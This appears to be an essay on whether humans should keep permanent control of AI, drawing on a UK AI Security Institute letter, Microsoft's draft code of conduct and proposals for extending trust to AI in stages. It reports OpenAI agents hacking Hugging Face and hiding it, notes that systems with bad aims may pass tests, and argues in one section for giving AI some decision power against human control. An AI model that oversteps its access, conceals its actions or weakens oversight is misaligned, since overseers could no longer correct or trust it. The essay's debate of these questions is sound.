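In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), two of the institute's directors warned that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also called the evidence on safety techniques inadequate for more capable systems and said current methods have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).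 As a sign of how far automation has gone, the institute noted that the work OpenAI's research agents did in September, measured by usage, was worth roughly twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares.

Microsoft had taken a similar position in September with a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control. The code ranks predictable safety and control above all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). Models must stay within the task an operator sets, and any other AI they pass work to must accept the same limits. They must also never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any violation of the code as a failure,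 according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026). A model that did a job well but got around a security barrier to finish it would therefore have failed.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described a July incident as "a warning shot": about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the code and plans to start using a revised version in 2027. The code fits the aim Microsoft AI set out earlier in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which was to build very capable systems for particular problems instead of one unlimited and highly autonomous system.

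Rules like these protect formal authority better than real authority. A model could comply with every shutdown order and still determine a country's energy policy, if ministers had stopped forming their own views and nobody had a reason to issue one. Burnham's first condition partly addresses this, because people can intervene usefully only if they can tell when the system is wrong.

### The case against permanent human control

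Human control also preserves human mistakes. Doctors warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol could poison the public, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. A better decision-maker might have acted decades earlier and saved many lives. Better advice might not have been enough, since people already had the warning and companies had money at stake. The example supports giving a good system some power to decide as well as advise, which a promise to keep humans in control forever would rule out.

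It also matters which humans have control. A model that never resists correction by "authorised people" is only as good as those people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group with obedient AI systems could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. That risk is hard to reconcile with a simple demand for obedience. The KGB unit of 1991 protected Russians by refusing an order that a perfectly obedient system would have carried out.

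Defenders of human control can reply that a model may refuse some orders without having power of its own. Microsoft's draft already provides for such refusals, with red lines that bind users and operators and rule out help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. An AI that refuses to help with a coup is much less dangerous than one with the authority to remove a president it considers corrupt. Handing power to an AI would also leave power with whoever is in charge, because somebody has to choose its aims and decide when it takes over. A ruler could call his own program impartial, which the opposition in Albania suspects is already happening.

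The reply is a good argument against transferring power soon, but a weaker one for the claim that humans should "always" keep control. If people wait longer than necessary to trust AI, they lose the benefits of better decisions in the meantime, which may be large. If they give up control to a system with bad aims, they may never get it back. That difference is a good reason to wait, but it gets weaker as people get better at checking a system's aims. Human control also has one of the advantages Yudkowsky wanted from his machine, since Athenians who had promised to keep human judgement in charge for ever would at least have left later generations free to abolish slavery.

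### Extending trust in stages

Some recent proposals would widen an AI's authority gradually as evidence accumulates. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it expects AI systems to get more room to act on their own as trust in them improves. It considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step, which it wants to avoid taking now wherever possible.

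In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), the safety researcher Josh Clymer suggests that developers first try to build AI researchers that are about as capable as human experts and at least as trustworthy, then hand safety research over to them. This is a more modest target than a trustworthy superintelligence, and people can still test systems at that level fairly well. The AI researchers would then have to work out how to trust their more capable successors, and they could put more time and labour into the problem than people could. The first handover is the weak point, because a mistake there could pass from each generation to the next.

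How much evidence a government needs also depends on what it could lose. Suppose p is the chance that the system's aims are good, G is the gain from deferring if they are, and L is the loss if they are not. Deferring is worthwhile on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or L/G < p/(1 − p).

If people are 99 percent confident that a system's aims are good, the expected benefit of delegating to it outweighs the risk only when the possible loss is less than 99 times the gain. A city could reasonably let such a system set its bus timetable, because people would notice a bad one within days and bring back the old one. The same confidence would not justify giving the system permanent command of an army, where the loss might be thousands of times the gain. Tomašev and colleagues' demand for stricter safeguards on irreversible tasks follows the same reasoning. It is hard to estimate how likely a system's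 aims are to be good, since the systems whose aims matter most may also be the best at passing tests.

Burnham's plan would let outsiders help produce that estimate. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has offered to evaluate companies' models independently.

A legislature could also grant authority for a fixed period, so that it ends unless members vote to renew it. Without an end date, the system stays in place until somebody organises a majority against it. But ending the arrangement is only realistic if someone else can still do the work. If a finance ministry dismissed its forecasters in the first year, members might find in the fifth year that nobody could replace the system or tell them whether it had done well.
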